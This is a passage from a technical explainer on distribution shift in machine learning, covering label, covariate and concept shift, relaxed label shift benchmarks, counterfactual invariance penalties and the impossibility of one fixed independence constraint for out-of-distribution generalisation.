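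Both estimators can do harm if the shift is actually a covariate shift. They would still return 0.9, so their agreement is not evidence of label shift. The true share of label 1 would be 0.644, which EM estimates after its first round and then moves away from in every later round. The full correction makes the classifier always predict 1, which would be wrong 35.6% of the time, while the corrected probabilities would imply an error of only 10%.

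Label shift cannot produce a target with 90% a. Inverting the matrix would give q = 1.17, and a value above 1 would show that the label-shift assumption is wrong. EM keeps its estimate between 0 and 1, so it would return 1 with no warning.

### Why causal direction matters for unlabelled inputs

The share of *a* in the target changed the correct labels under label shift but not under covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues explain this difference by causal direction, assuming that a mechanism is independent of the distribution of its cause.

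When x causes y, p(x) is the distribution of the cause and p(y|x) is the mechanism. Learning more about p(x) therefore gives no information about p(y|x). For example, road temperatures may cluster around one daytime value and one night-time value, but the gap between the clusters need not fall at the freezing point.

When y causes x, the independent parts are p(y) and p(x|y). Both p(x) and p(y|x) depend on these same parts:

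p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x|y) and p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / p(x)

The inputs can therefore carry information about the labels. If images of the digits 1 and 7 form two clusters, the gap between them is a plausible place for the boundary. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) concludes that unlabelled data can in principle help in the anti-causal direction, but should not in the causal one.

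The argument originally concerned semi-supervised learning, in which labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution. Adaptation adds the problem of deciding what has changed. For anti-causal tasks, Schölkopf and colleagues first ask whether p(y) or p(x|y) changed. If p(y) changed, a method can recover the new prevalence as long as different prevalences produce different input distributions. An invertible confusion matrix, the condition Lipton and colleagues use, guarantees this.

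Schölkopf and colleagues checked the prediction against published experiments but did not prove it as a theorem. In one collection of 26 datasets, self-training, a semi-supervised method that trains a model on its own predictions, produced no significant improvement on the three causal datasets and helped on several of the others. For regression, where the model predicts a number, they found that unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anti-causal datasets (p = 0.0156) but did not significantly reduce it across the nine causal datasets (p = 0.65).

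This evidence is suggestive but limited. Schölkopf and colleagues classified the datasets by their own judgement, and a non-significant result on nine datasets does not show that the effect is zero. Later work adds support. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar findings for language tasks. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) simulates an anti-causal problem in which the avoidable error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

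Many tasks mix the two directions. A model that predicts lung disease may use smoking, which is a cause, and coughing, which is an effect. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) finds that unlabelled data can help in such cases, through the effects. It also shows that assuming covariate shift here means assuming that the change of setting does not directly affect coughing. If it did, coughing would be a collider between setting and disease, and conditioning on it would make p(y|x) differ between settings.

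### Concept shift

Concept shift can occur without changing the input distribution. If the association in the two-input example reverses while a and b remain equally common, the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, so no test on unlabelled data can detect the change. Even when p(x) does change, other kinds of shift can explain that change equally well.

A few target labels may be enough to reveal a large concept shift. The source rule is wrong 20% of the time under covariate shift and 80% of the time under the reversal. An engineer who labels nine random target inputs and decides by whether the rule gets most of them wrong will choose incorrectly about 2% of the time. The rule's error rate can't distinguish covariate shift from label shift, because it is 20% under both. Labels for b are the most useful for telling these two apart, since 20% of them would be 1 under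 covariate shift and 69% under label shift.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, looked for a way to choose which cases to label. They fitted one model to source labels and another to target labels, then searched for the kinds of input where the two disagreed. For an income classifier trained in California and used in Puerto Rico, disagreement was large among college-educated people in business and educational jobs, so a developer could focus further labelling on that group. The researchers also found that even a small labelled validation set from the target was very useful.

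Without labels, a method has to assume some limit on how the relation between x and y can change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the probability of a label given some features z to change, but assumes that the distribution of the remaining features given y and z stays the same. Suppose a medical test is positive for 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people at any age, and that 40% of both young and old people were sick in the source data. In the target data, 26% of the young and 62% of the old test positive. Solving the label-shift equation separately for each age group gives prevalences of 10% and 70%. The shift changes p(y|x), and it also changes p(x|y) because sick people are now older on average. The unlabelled data are still enough to recover the new relation.

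This calculation relies on knowing that age is the relevant feature. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes only that the labels and a small, unknown set of features have shifted. Its first theorem gives conditions under which the inputs still identify the target distribution. Roughly, the distribution of the unshifted features must differ enough between combinations of label and shifted features. If every feature may shift, the assumption no longer restricts the shift and the guarantee doesn't hold.

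Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, notes that fitting a sparse joint shift model may produce valid predictions without target labels. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) describes the sparse joint shift assumption as restrictive, because the distribution of the other features, given the label and the shifted features, must stay the same.

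Schölkopf and colleagues describe a restriction for numerical data in which each reading is a fixed function of its cause plus independent noise, and only the noise changes. Suppose the function's output has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, so source readings have a variance of 5. If target readings have a variance of 8, the noise variance has risen to 4. This is enough to calculate the new p(x|y) if the noise follows a bell curve. But a change in p(y) could cause the same increase, so the engineer can calculate p(x|y) from the inputs only by assuming that p(y) is fixed.

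Liu and colleagues measured how much concept shift, a change in p(y|x), contributes to accuracy loss in census, taxi and traffic-accident data. They examined 169 source–target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and divided each drop into a part due to changes in p(x) and a part due to changes in p(y|x). According to their results section, concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs, although the figure in their introduction is 80%. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, it accounted for 89% of a 10.3-point drop.

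They suspect missing variables are the cause. A census table omits many local economic and political factors that affect income, so people with identical records can have different prospects in different places. Changes in p(y|x) mattered less over time, explaining only 13% of the drop when they trained a model of public health insurance coverage on data from 2010 and tested it on data from 2017.

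Later studies broadly support the finding for tabular data. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds that changes in p(y|x) are the most common. Algorithms designed for robustness performed no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 shifts between places, but draws them from three of the same census tasks, so it adds little independent evidence about other fields.

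These figures show how often covariate shift fails as an explanation. They do not measure how common concept shift is, where both conditionals change, because label shift also changes p(y|x). The 169 pairs were also chosen because accuracy had dropped sharply, which leaves out milder shifts. The results may not carry over to images, where Liu and colleagues expect changes in p(y|x) to be rarer because the pixels usually contain most of the information a person needs to assign the label. Image labels can still change, as with Mount Sinai's more liberal labelling of radiographs.

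Measuring these changes also requires the source and target inputs to overlap, because p_s(y|x) is undefined for an input that never occurs in the source. Liu and colleagues compare the two conditionals only on inputs that are reasonably common in both. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a different definition of concept shift that remains valid when the source and target inputs do not match, and proves that it can be estimated from finite samples.

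### Mixed shifts

Even a change in disease prevalence rarely happens alone. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, use this example to motivate *relaxed label shift*, in which p(y) can change freely and p(x|y) can change a little. Formally, for a measure of distance D between distributions and a small ε:

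max over y of D(p_s(x|y), p_t(x|y)) ≤ ε

If p(x|y) changes even slightly, the label-shift correction is no longer guaranteed to help. In the two-input example, suppose that p(a|1) and p(a|0) may each differ by up to 0.05 from their source values of 0.8 and 0.2. If 74% of target inputs are a, the share of label 1 could then be anywhere from about 0.82 to 0.98, instead of exactly 0.9. The correction increases the error from 16.8% to 18.3% at the lower end of that range and reduces it from 24.8% to 1.7% at the upper end. In this example, the possible increase in error is much smaller than the possible reduction.

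*RLSbench* tests whether similar corrections work on real data. Its 14 datasets of images, text and tables supply 56 source–target pairs in which p(x|y) differs naturally. Garg and colleagues resampled the target data to change the label proportions by varying amounts, which produced 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models and compared 13 popular adaptation methods, including several test-time ones, with a model trained only on the source data.

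Most methods helped when the label proportions changed little or not at all. When the proportions changed severely, nearly all of the methods performed worse, often worse than the unadapted source model. Garg and colleagues then added two corrections. They resampled the target data during adaptation to balance the model's predicted labels, and afterwards reweighted its outputs using an estimate of the target label proportions, p_t(y). The corrections often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the label proportions changed greatly, and altered accuracy by less than half a point when they stayed the same.

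Tent and BN-adapt, two test-time methods that adjust a network's normalisation layers, lost a lot of accuracy when label proportions changed greatly. When corrected for these changes, they often outperformed every other method on the most extreme shifts. Reweighting could slightly reduce their accuracy when the proportions had barely changed. The best combination of method and correction differed between images, text and tables. For text, it was the source model with reweighted outputs.

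These results are encouraging for label-shift corrections because the estimators worked even though their central assumption was false. But the changes in label proportions were artificial, and nobody has established how small ε was in these datasets. Garg and colleagues observed that the estimators' success depended on how p(x|y) had changed, but left a mathematical account for future work.

Later work has run into the same difficulty. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) reports that, based on visual inspection, even CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and a later recreation of it might differ too much for a small ε. Its experiments therefore used artificially altered images to control the size of the change.

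Other researchers allow larger changes but require them to follow a particular form. In *factorizable joint shift*, the ratio p_t(x, y)/p_s(x, y) must equal one function of x multiplied by one function of y. Covariate shift and label shift are both special cases, so assuming factorizable joint shift leaves the two-input example unresolved. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends the EM estimate of label proportions to more general kinds of label.

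## What did Veitch and colleagues show about causal structure?

In many mixed shifts, p(x|y) changes because a spurious attribute, such as the metal token on the chest films, becomes more or less common within each class. A developer can try to keep this change from harming accuracy by training the model to ignore the attribute. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the right statistical constraint for doing this depends on the causal structure of the data.

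Veitch and colleagues began with *stress tests*, in which a developer edits an irrelevant part of an input and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review should not change the predicted sentiment. It was unclear how passing such tests relates to accuracy on new data. The edited examples can also be hard to produce, and in 2021 no general method could automatically change the sentiment of an arbitrary document.

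To make the requirement precise, let x(z) be the input that would have arisen if the attribute had taken the value z, with everything else unchanged. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to z if, for all values z and z′,

f(x(z)) = f(x(z′))

with exceptions of probability zero. The definition applies to each individual input. Ordinary data contain only one version of each review, so they cannot show directly whether a predictor satisfies it.

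### Two graphs for an input in three parts

The causal relations inside a text are complicated, and listing every relevant feature, such as topic, tone and writing quality, would be impractical. Veitch and colleagues instead divide x into three parts according to their relations with y and z. In simpler notation than theirs:

- The *core*, c, is the part that z does not affect.
- The *mixed part*, m, is the part that z affects and that also has a causal link with y.
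- The *irrelevant part*, r, is the part that z affects but that has no causal link with y.

In their causal example, a model reads a product review and predicts how many "helpful" votes it received. The attribute z is the review's sentiment. People vote after reading, so x causes y, and the graph has arrows from c and m to y and from z to m and r. The review's topic could belong to c. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which get more votes, so detail could belong to m. The choice between "great" and "bad" could belong to r.

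In their anti-causal example, a model predicts a reviewer's star rating of a film from the text of the review, and z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the arrows now run from y to c and m, while z still affects m and r. Replacing a comedy actor's name with a romantic lead's should not change the predicted rating.

In both graphs, y and z may also be associated without either affecting the other. Confounding can cause this. Books might attract more positive reviews than clothes, and book buyers might be more likely to click "helpful". Selection can also cause it. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. Horror then predicts a high rating within the dataset. A model trained on such data tends to use r as a clue to z, and z as a clue to y.

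Veitch and colleagues call the association *purely spurious* if the label y is independent of x given c and z. The mixed part then contains no information about y beyond what c and z provide.

### Deriving the constraints

If z takes discrete values, a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on c. For such a predictor f, any independence between c and z must also hold between f(x) and z. The independences in Theorem 3.2 follow from applying the rules for open and closed paths to the graphs.

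In anti-causal data, every path from c to z passes through y, and the arrow between y and c points away from y. This means y is not a collider on any of these paths, so conditioning on it closes them all. An invariant predictor must satisfy

f(x) ⊥ z | y

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among films with the same true rating, the predictions must have the same distribution in every genre.

In causal data with confounding by a hidden variable u, the paths are c → y ← u → z and c → y ← m ← z. Here y is a collider on both, so they are closed as long as nobody conditions on y. An invariant predictor must satisfy

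f(x) ⊥ z

Conditioning on y would open both paths. Among reviews with many helpful votes, one on an unpromising topic probably got its votes for another reason, such as being about a book. That review is therefore more likely to be positive, even though topic and sentiment are independent overall.

In causal data with selection, S indicates whether a case entered the dataset. Both y and z affect S, and the dataset contains only selected cases, so the path c → y → S ← z is open. Conditioning on y closes this path but would open c → y ← m ← z. The theorem therefore also assumes that the association is purely spurious, which removes the influence of m. The constraint is then again f(x) ⊥ z | y.

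The theorem does not cover causal data with both confounding and selection, because conditioning on y would open the confounding path and not conditioning on it would leave the selection path open.

In fairness research, where z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, the constraint f(x) ⊥ z is called *demographic parity* and f(x) ⊥ z | y is called *equalized odds*. Counterfactual invariance is called *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group.

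A predictor can satisfy f(x) ⊥ z | y and still violate f(x) ⊥ z. Suppose that 70% of the comedies in a dataset have good ratings, compared with 30% of the horror films. A predictor that uses only c predicts a good rating for 80% of the films that have one and 20% of those that don't, whatever the genre, so it satisfies f(x) ⊥ z | y exactly. But it predicts a good rating for 62% of comedies and 38% of horror films, which violates f(x) ⊥ z. Penalising that violation would push training away from this predictor, even though it does not use genre.

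To apply a constraint, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

training loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The penalty uses *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of distance between distributions. The *marginal penalty* compares the model's outputs for z = 0 with its outputs for z = 1, which enforces f(x) ⊥ z. The *conditional penalty* makes the same comparison within each label and sums the results, which enforces f(x) ⊥ z | y. One training dataset is enough, but it must record z or a proxy for it, such as a star rating in place of sentiment.

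The attribute z is a property of each example, such as a review's sentiment, rather than a label for the dataset it came from. Many other methods require a model's features to have the same distribution in every domain, for example on every website that supplies reviews. Veitch and colleagues point out that this requirement can lead to a similar formula for a different reason. A prediction may properly depend on differences between websites even when it should ignore a review's sentiment.

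### Why not impose both constraints?

A developer who is unsure of the causal structure might want to enforce both constraints. For a binary label that is associated with z, this makes the predictor useless. Let q₀ and q₁ be the shares of label 1 among cases with z = 0 and z = 1, and let t₀ and t₁ be the probabilities that f(x) takes some value v when y = 0 and y = 1. The proof takes two lines:

1. If f(x) ⊥ z | y, then p(f(x) = v | z) = t₀ + q_z(t₁ − t₀).
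2. If also f(x) ⊥ z, this probability is the same for both values of z, so (q₁ − q₀)(t₁ − t₀) = 0.

Because y and z are associated, q₁ and q₀ differ, so t₁ must equal t₀. This holds for every value v, so f(x) has the same distribution whichever label is correct, which means it is independent of y.

Enforcing the constraints only approximately doesn't help much. In the film example, q₁ and q₀ differ by 0.4. If a predictor satisfies the conditional constraint exactly and its share of positive predictions differs by at most 5 percentage points between genres, then t₁ − t₀ is at most 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. If good and bad films are equally common, the predictor's accuracy is at most about 56%, compared with 80% for the predictor that uses only c.

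With three or more labels, a predictor can satisfy both constraints and still keep some information about the label. For example, if z affects only the balance between the first two labels, the predictor can recognise the third perfectly as long as it treats the first two alike. Veitch and colleagues therefore call the constraints "generally incompatible". They warn that imposing the wrong one may fail to encourage invariance or may discard useful information. Kaur and colleagues later extended the argument to every fixed constraint.

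The choice is difficult for the chest radiographs because their causal direction is debatable. If the disease causes the radiograph and the label records the disease, then among patients with the same diagnosis, the network's outputs should not depend on the token. If the label is a radiologist's reading of the radiograph and the hospital is a confounder, the constraint is f(x) ⊥ z, so the network would have to flag the same share of radiographs with each hospital's token, even though pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH.

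### When does an invariant predictor carry over to new data?

Ignoring a spurious attribute should help when its association with the label changes. To make this precise, Veitch and colleagues call two distributions *causally compatible* if they follow the same causal graph, have the same p(y), and differ only in the distribution of the confounder or in the selection rule. For example, books might be rare in the training data but common when the model is in use, or a site might train a model on popular films and then use it on all films.

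Theorem 4.2 concerns the best invariant predictor, meaning the one with the lowest expected loss among all invariant predictors, where the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. The best invariant predictor for the source is also the best invariant predictor for every causally compatible target if one of these conditions holds:

- The data are anti-causal.
- The data are causal, there is no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
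- The data are causal, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the effects of c and the confounder on y are additive.

For both losses, the best invariant predictor is the average of y given c, E[y|c], so the proof has to show that this average is the same in both domains. In anti-causal data, p(c|y) doesn't depend on the confounder or the selection rule, and p(y) is fixed by assumption. By Bayes' rule, p(y|c) is therefore also the same in both domains. The proof for causal data with selection is almost identical.

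Causal data with confounding need additivity because the confounder u can change how c relates to y. Suppose c is equally often 0 and 1, y = c when u = 0, and y = 1 − c when u = 1. If u = 1 in 20% of source cases and 80% of target cases, the probability of label 1 given c = 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The share of label 1 is still one half, so the two domains are causally compatible. Using only c does not protect against this reversal, which is the same one as in the concept-shift column of the two-input example.

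Additivity rules out such interactions. It means that

y = g(c) + h(u) + noise

where the noise averages zero for every value of c. Because c and u are independent, E[y|c] equals g(c) plus the average of h(u). That average cannot change between domains, because neither the average of y nor the average of g(c) changes.

The requirement that p(y) stay fixed excludes ordinary label shift and many practical cases, including the move from Mount Sinai to Indiana. For anti-causal data, the proof suggests a way to handle changes in p(y). Because p(c|y) is stable, the label-shift correction should work for a predictor that uses only c, although the theorem does not include this step.

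The theorem also compares invariant predictors only with one another, and another kind of predictor may do better. Theorem 4.4 is therefore about the *minimax* predictor, which has the lowest worst-case loss over all causally compatible domains. The best invariant predictor is generally not minimax, because it ignores the mixed part m even when m is useful in every domain.

Suppose that x is 1 when y and z are both 1, and 0 otherwise. All of x then belongs to the mixed part, so an invariant predictor must give the same answer for every input. If the two labels are equally common, it is wrong half the time. Predicting the value of x is wrong only when y = 1 and z = 0. If z is also balanced and is independent of y, that happens 25% of the time, and it can't happen more than 50% of the time in any causally compatible domain.

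The two predictors are the same if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and every value of z that occurs appears with at least two labels. A predictor that uses z may do well in one domain because certain values of z usually appear with certain labels there. But another selection rule can favour the same values of z with different labels, which creates a compatible domain where this predictor does worse than the invariant one.

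### The experiments

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties by fine-tuning BERT, an early pretrained language model, on four tasks. Three used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The fourth used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Label y | Attribute z | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
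| Reviews with artificial suffixes | High or low star rating | Suffix on common words | Conditional |
| Reviews, anti-causal | Whether the product has a "Clothing" tag | Star rating, as a proxy for sentiment | Conditional |
| Reviews, causal | Many or few "helpful" votes | Star rating, as a proxy for sentiment | Marginal |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Negation word in the second sentence | Conditional |

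For the review tasks, they set the strength of the association to 0.3 in the training data, so p(y = 0|z = 0) and p(y = 1|z = 1) were both 0.3. A model that predicted the opposite of z would be right 70% of the time in training. If the association rose to 0.8, the same model would be right only 20% of the time.

Because the suffixes were artificial, the researchers could run exact stress tests. They attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the", then swapped the endings to create a counterfactual version of each review. With the conditional penalty, the swap changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels (about 52 of the 3,699 test reviews), compared with 2.8% (about 104) for the best result with the marginal penalty. A model that always gives the same answer would never change its prediction, so accuracy matters too. The conditional penalty had little effect on accuracy,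 while a marginal penalty strong enough to make the predicted probabilities similarly stable severely reduced it.

For the other two review tasks, the stress test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made the models less sensitive to these changes in both tasks. On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than they were without a penalty.

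The researchers also varied the association in the test data. The accuracy of models trained without a penalty fell sharply as the association moved away from its training value, and on the causal data it was worse than chance when the association was 0.8. Accuracy fell less for models with the matching penalty, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set because they did not rely on the spurious association.

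Veitch and colleagues created the association in the causal task artificially by requiring different numbers of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews, so the label depended directly on z. This resembles biased measurement more than a hidden common cause. The marginal constraint is still appropriate because y remains a collider between c and z, but the task does not directly test natural confounding.

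MNLI contains an association between negation words and the contradiction label that the researchers did not create. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit an assigned label, which makes the task anti-causal, and they often used words such as "not" when asked for a contradiction. Veitch and colleagues grouped the examples by label and by whether they contained a negation word, then measured accuracy in the worst group. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with only a small loss in overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve on the unpenalised model. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

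The results fit the theory well, especially the harm from the mismatched penalty. But they come from one base model tested only on text, and the researchers already knew or had constructed the causal direction of each task.

### Does satisfying the constraint make a predictor invariant?

Every invariant predictor satisfies the constraint for its causal structure, but a predictor can satisfy it without being invariant. Suppose c is a single bit that is 0 and 1 equally often in every genre, and f predicts a good rating when c and z differ. Half of all comedies and half of all horror films then receive a good prediction, so f(x) ⊥ z holds, but changing any film's genre reverses its prediction. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap and regard it as a basic limit of data without counterfactual examples.

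Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, examined how large the gap can be. They considered a binary outcome with the same distribution for z = 0 and z = 1, and described every causal model that could have produced the data. If the outcome is 0 half the time, the share of individual outcomes that stay the same when z changes could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the outcome is 0 in 90% of cases, the share must be at least 80%, but only because the outcome varies so little. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences can by itself set a lower limit on this share.

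Veitch and colleagues also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant only if none of its inputs depends on z. If z affects every recorded variable, the only invariant predictors are those that give the same answer for every input. "Almost all" is meant in a technical sense, and the exceptions can matter in practice. The researchers deliberately built one by adding an artificial suffix that depends on z to Amazon reviews. The review as a whole then depends on z, but a predictor that ignores the suffix is invariant and can still be useful.

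In the experiments, the matching penalty nevertheless reduced sensitivity to edits. Training may do little to encourage a network to learn effects that cancel exactly, as they do in the single-bit example, but the penalty does not prevent it.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, rule out such cancellations by assuming *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it. Under this assumption, they prove that invariance and the matching constraint are equivalent for purely spurious associations. Faithfulness is harder to defend for a model trained to satisfy the constraint, because training favors any combination of features that lowers the penalty, including one whose effects cancel.

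They also add a third constraint, *calibration* (y ⊥ z | f(x)), meaning the same prediction is equally reliable in every group. It applies when z and the input determine who enters the dataset, as when a bank has records only for people who chose to become its customers. To illustrate the three cases, Anthis and Veitch added a simulated protected attribute and three kinds of bias to a census dataset on income. The table shows how far a counterfactually fair predictor departed from each constraint, where zero means it satisfied the constraint.

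| Source of bias | Demographic parity, f(x) ⊥ z | Equalized odds, f(x) ⊥ z \| y | Calibration, y ⊥ z \| f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error in the label | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the inputs | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each case, the predictor came close to satisfying only the constraint that the theory assigns to that kind of bias. Its accuracy on unbiased data was only slightly higher than an ordinary predictor's under measurement error (82.0% versus 80.3%) and selection on the label (86.6% versus 85.7%), and no higher under selection on the inputs.

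In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) look for a constraint that guarantees a weaker form of invariance, in which changing z leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged among cases with the same observed values. They show that a particular conditional independence is sufficient if the causal graph is known and the observed data fully reveal certain hidden noise variables. They describe the second condition as strong and untestable. Applying the guarantee to the graphs of Veitch and colleagues also requires y and z to be unconfounded, which rules out one of the main sources of spurious association. In tests on those graphs, the new method performed about as well as the original penalties, even when y and z were confounded.

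Quinzan and colleagues' method also handles continuous attributes and several attributes at once. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) develops another penalty for conditional independence and tests it on their benchmarks. *DISCO* (2025) proves that, for its own causal graph, conditional independence given y removes certain indirect and spurious effects across a population. This population-level property is weaker than giving the same prediction for both versions of every input.

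Veitch and colleagues consider their restrictive causal graphs the paper's main limitation. They assume that c is associated with z only through the paths described above, but a common cause could also link the two. The inpatients at Mount Sinai were probably sicker than the outpatients elsewhere, so the hospital's token may be associated with worse-looking lungs even though it has no effect on them. Penalising that association would then discard medical information.

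A hidden confounder can also affect the input directly. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, study causal tasks in which u influences both x and y. They write

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|u, x) p(u|x)

where the sum runs over the values of u. Even if p(y|u, x) never changes, p(u|x) can differ between training and use, so covariate shift does not hold although x causes y. Yu and colleagues note that this graph alone is not enough to identify a stable predictor from the training data. They add further assumptions, including that a comparison of a text's representations before and after fine-tuning can reveal a stable component. Their method outperformed standard alternatives on text with artificially added spurious correlations.

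## What did Kaur and colleagues prove, and does it reach test-time adaptation?

Veitch and colleagues compared two constraints for a single spurious attribute and found that they conflict. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether any one constraint could work for every attribute. They studied domain generalisation, where a developer trains a model on several domains and tests it on a new one. They wanted to explain why methods that did well on one kind of shift in earlier benchmarks failed on another. Many of these methods impose the same independence constraint on every dataset. Real data can also combine shifts, as when satellite images differ by both year and region, and each attribute may need a different constraint.

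### Four ways an attribute can relate to the label

Kaur and colleagues describe all these cases with one *canonical graph*. Hidden causal features, c, have arrows to the label y and the input x, and each spurious attribute z has an arrow to x. As in the graphs of Veitch and colleagues, z does not affect c. The graph has no mixed part, so c contains everything in the input that causes the label. Another attribute, e, records the domain, such as the hospital, and can affect the other attributes.

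The graph leaves open how z relates to y. There are four possibilities:

- **Independent.** z and y are unrelated. Hospitals stain tissue slides differently, for example, whether or not the tissue contains a tumour.
- **Causal.** y affects z. The researchers who made Waterbirds, a set of composite images, pasted most water birds onto water backgrounds and most land birds onto land.
- **Confounded.** A hidden common cause u affects both. Kaur and colleagues put the region shown in a satellite image here, because some regions are easier to collect images from and land use differs between regions.
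- **Selected.** y and z both affect whether a case enters the dataset, as with the horror films that needed 100 reviews.

In this list, a "causal relation" is an arrow from the label to the attribute. It is separate from the task's causal direction, which concerns the input and the label.

How an attribute relates to the label depends on the dataset as well as the attribute. The hospital may be independent of the label in a collection of tumour slides, but it was strongly associated with pneumonia in the chest radiographs.

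### Which constraints hold for each relation

A model that used only c would be safe from changes in z, but c is hidden. Kaur and colleagues therefore work out which independences c satisfies and require the model's representation f(x) to satisfy them too. Their Proposition 3.1 gives the following list:

| Relation between z and y | Independences that c satisfies |
|---|---|
| Independent | c ⊥ z; c ⊥ e; c ⊥ z \| y; c ⊥ z \| e; c ⊥ z \| y, e |
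| Causal | c ⊥ e; c ⊥ z \| y; c ⊥ z \| y, e |
| Confounded | c ⊥ z; c ⊥ e; c ⊥ z \| e |
| Selected | c ⊥ z \| y; c ⊥ z \| y, e |

In the confounded row, c ⊥ z holds for the reason Veitch and colleagues gave, which is that the path c → y ← u → z is closed because y is a collider on it. Conditioning on the domain e leaves the path closed, so c ⊥ z | e. Every path from c to e also contains a collider, so c ⊥ e. Conditioning on y would open the path through u.

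For example, let c and u be fair coin flips, let y be 1 if either of them is 1, and let z equal u. Among cases with y = 1, c is always 1 when z = 0 but only half the time when z = 1. A penalty that compares the model's outputs across values of z within each label would therefore push the model away from using c, even though c and z are independent overall.

In the selected row, c ⊥ z | y also matches the earlier result, because conditioning on y closes the path c → y → S ← z that the selection S opens. The independence still holds when we condition on e as well. The constraint c ⊥ e fails because e affects z, which extends the open path to c → y → S ← z ← e.

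The confounded and selected rows have no constraint in common. The conflict remains when the distribution of c differs between domains, for instance because more women visit one hospital. In that case, only the constraints that condition on e still hold: c ⊥ z | e for a confounded attribute, and c ⊥ z | y, e for a causal or selected one. An independent attribute satisfies both.

### From the table to the impossibility theorem

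The table alone does not show that a model needs these constraints. Theorem 2.1 supplies that step, using the idea of a *risk-invariant* predictor, which has the same expected loss on every distribution in a stated family. The family here consists of distributions that fit the graph and differ in p(z|y), while p(y|c) stays fixed. According to the theorem, every independence that c satisfies is necessary for risk invariance over this family. The proof runs as follows:

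1. Suppose that c satisfies a constraint and the predictor does not. The predictor cannot then be a function of c alone, so it must also depend on z.
2. Take two distributions with the same p(c, y) and the same p(z), but with different p(z|y).
3. Split the prediction into a factor that depends only on c and a factor that also depends on z. The c factor contributes the same loss in both distributions. The other factor does not, because z now has a different association with y.

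Theorem 3.1 combines this with the table. For any fixed constraint, there is some relation under which c violates that constraint but satisfies a different one. Kaur and colleagues conclude that an algorithm with a single fixed constraint cannot produce a risk-invariant predictor for every kind of shift. Corollary 3.2 extends this result to datasets with only one attribute, so the difficulty does not come from combining several attributes.

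The conclusion is too strong if taken literally. A model that always gives the same answer satisfies every constraint, and its loss never changes because p(y) is the same throughout the family. Theorem 2.1 also has less trivial exceptions. Suppose x consists of c and z, the two labels are equally common, c indicates the right label 80% of the time, and y affects z. When z is 0, a predictor gives each label a probability of 50%. When z is 1, it overconfidently gives the label indicated by c a probability of 96.4%. The expected log loss is 0.693 in both cases, so the predictor is risk-invariant even though its output depends on z within each label.

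Neither exception is a good predictor. In their list of contributions, Kaur and colleagues claim only that a fixed constraint cannot yield an *optimal* classifier on all datasets, which is easier to defend. Suppose c can be recovered from x, and the family includes a distribution in which z adds nothing to what c reveals about y. Predicting p(y|c) gives the lowest possible log loss on that distribution and has the same loss throughout the family, so it is the best risk-invariant predictor. Its loss in the example is 0.50. For a binary label associated with z, no informative predictor satisfies both f(x) ⊥ z and f(x) ⊥ z | y. Whichever of these constraints a developer fixes in advance will exclude p(y|c) under either the confounded or the selected relation.

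The wording of Theorem 3.1 also covers constraints that its proof does not examine. Every entry in the table makes c independent of an attribute. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), a widely used method, instead requires y ⊥ e | f(x), meaning that the same features imply the same label probabilities in every domain. The features c satisfy this constraint under all four relations, because p(y|c) is fixed throughout the family by definition. So this constraint is valid for every relation, but it may not be enough to remove z. If z has the same association with y in all the training domains, a model that uses only z also satisfies the constraint.

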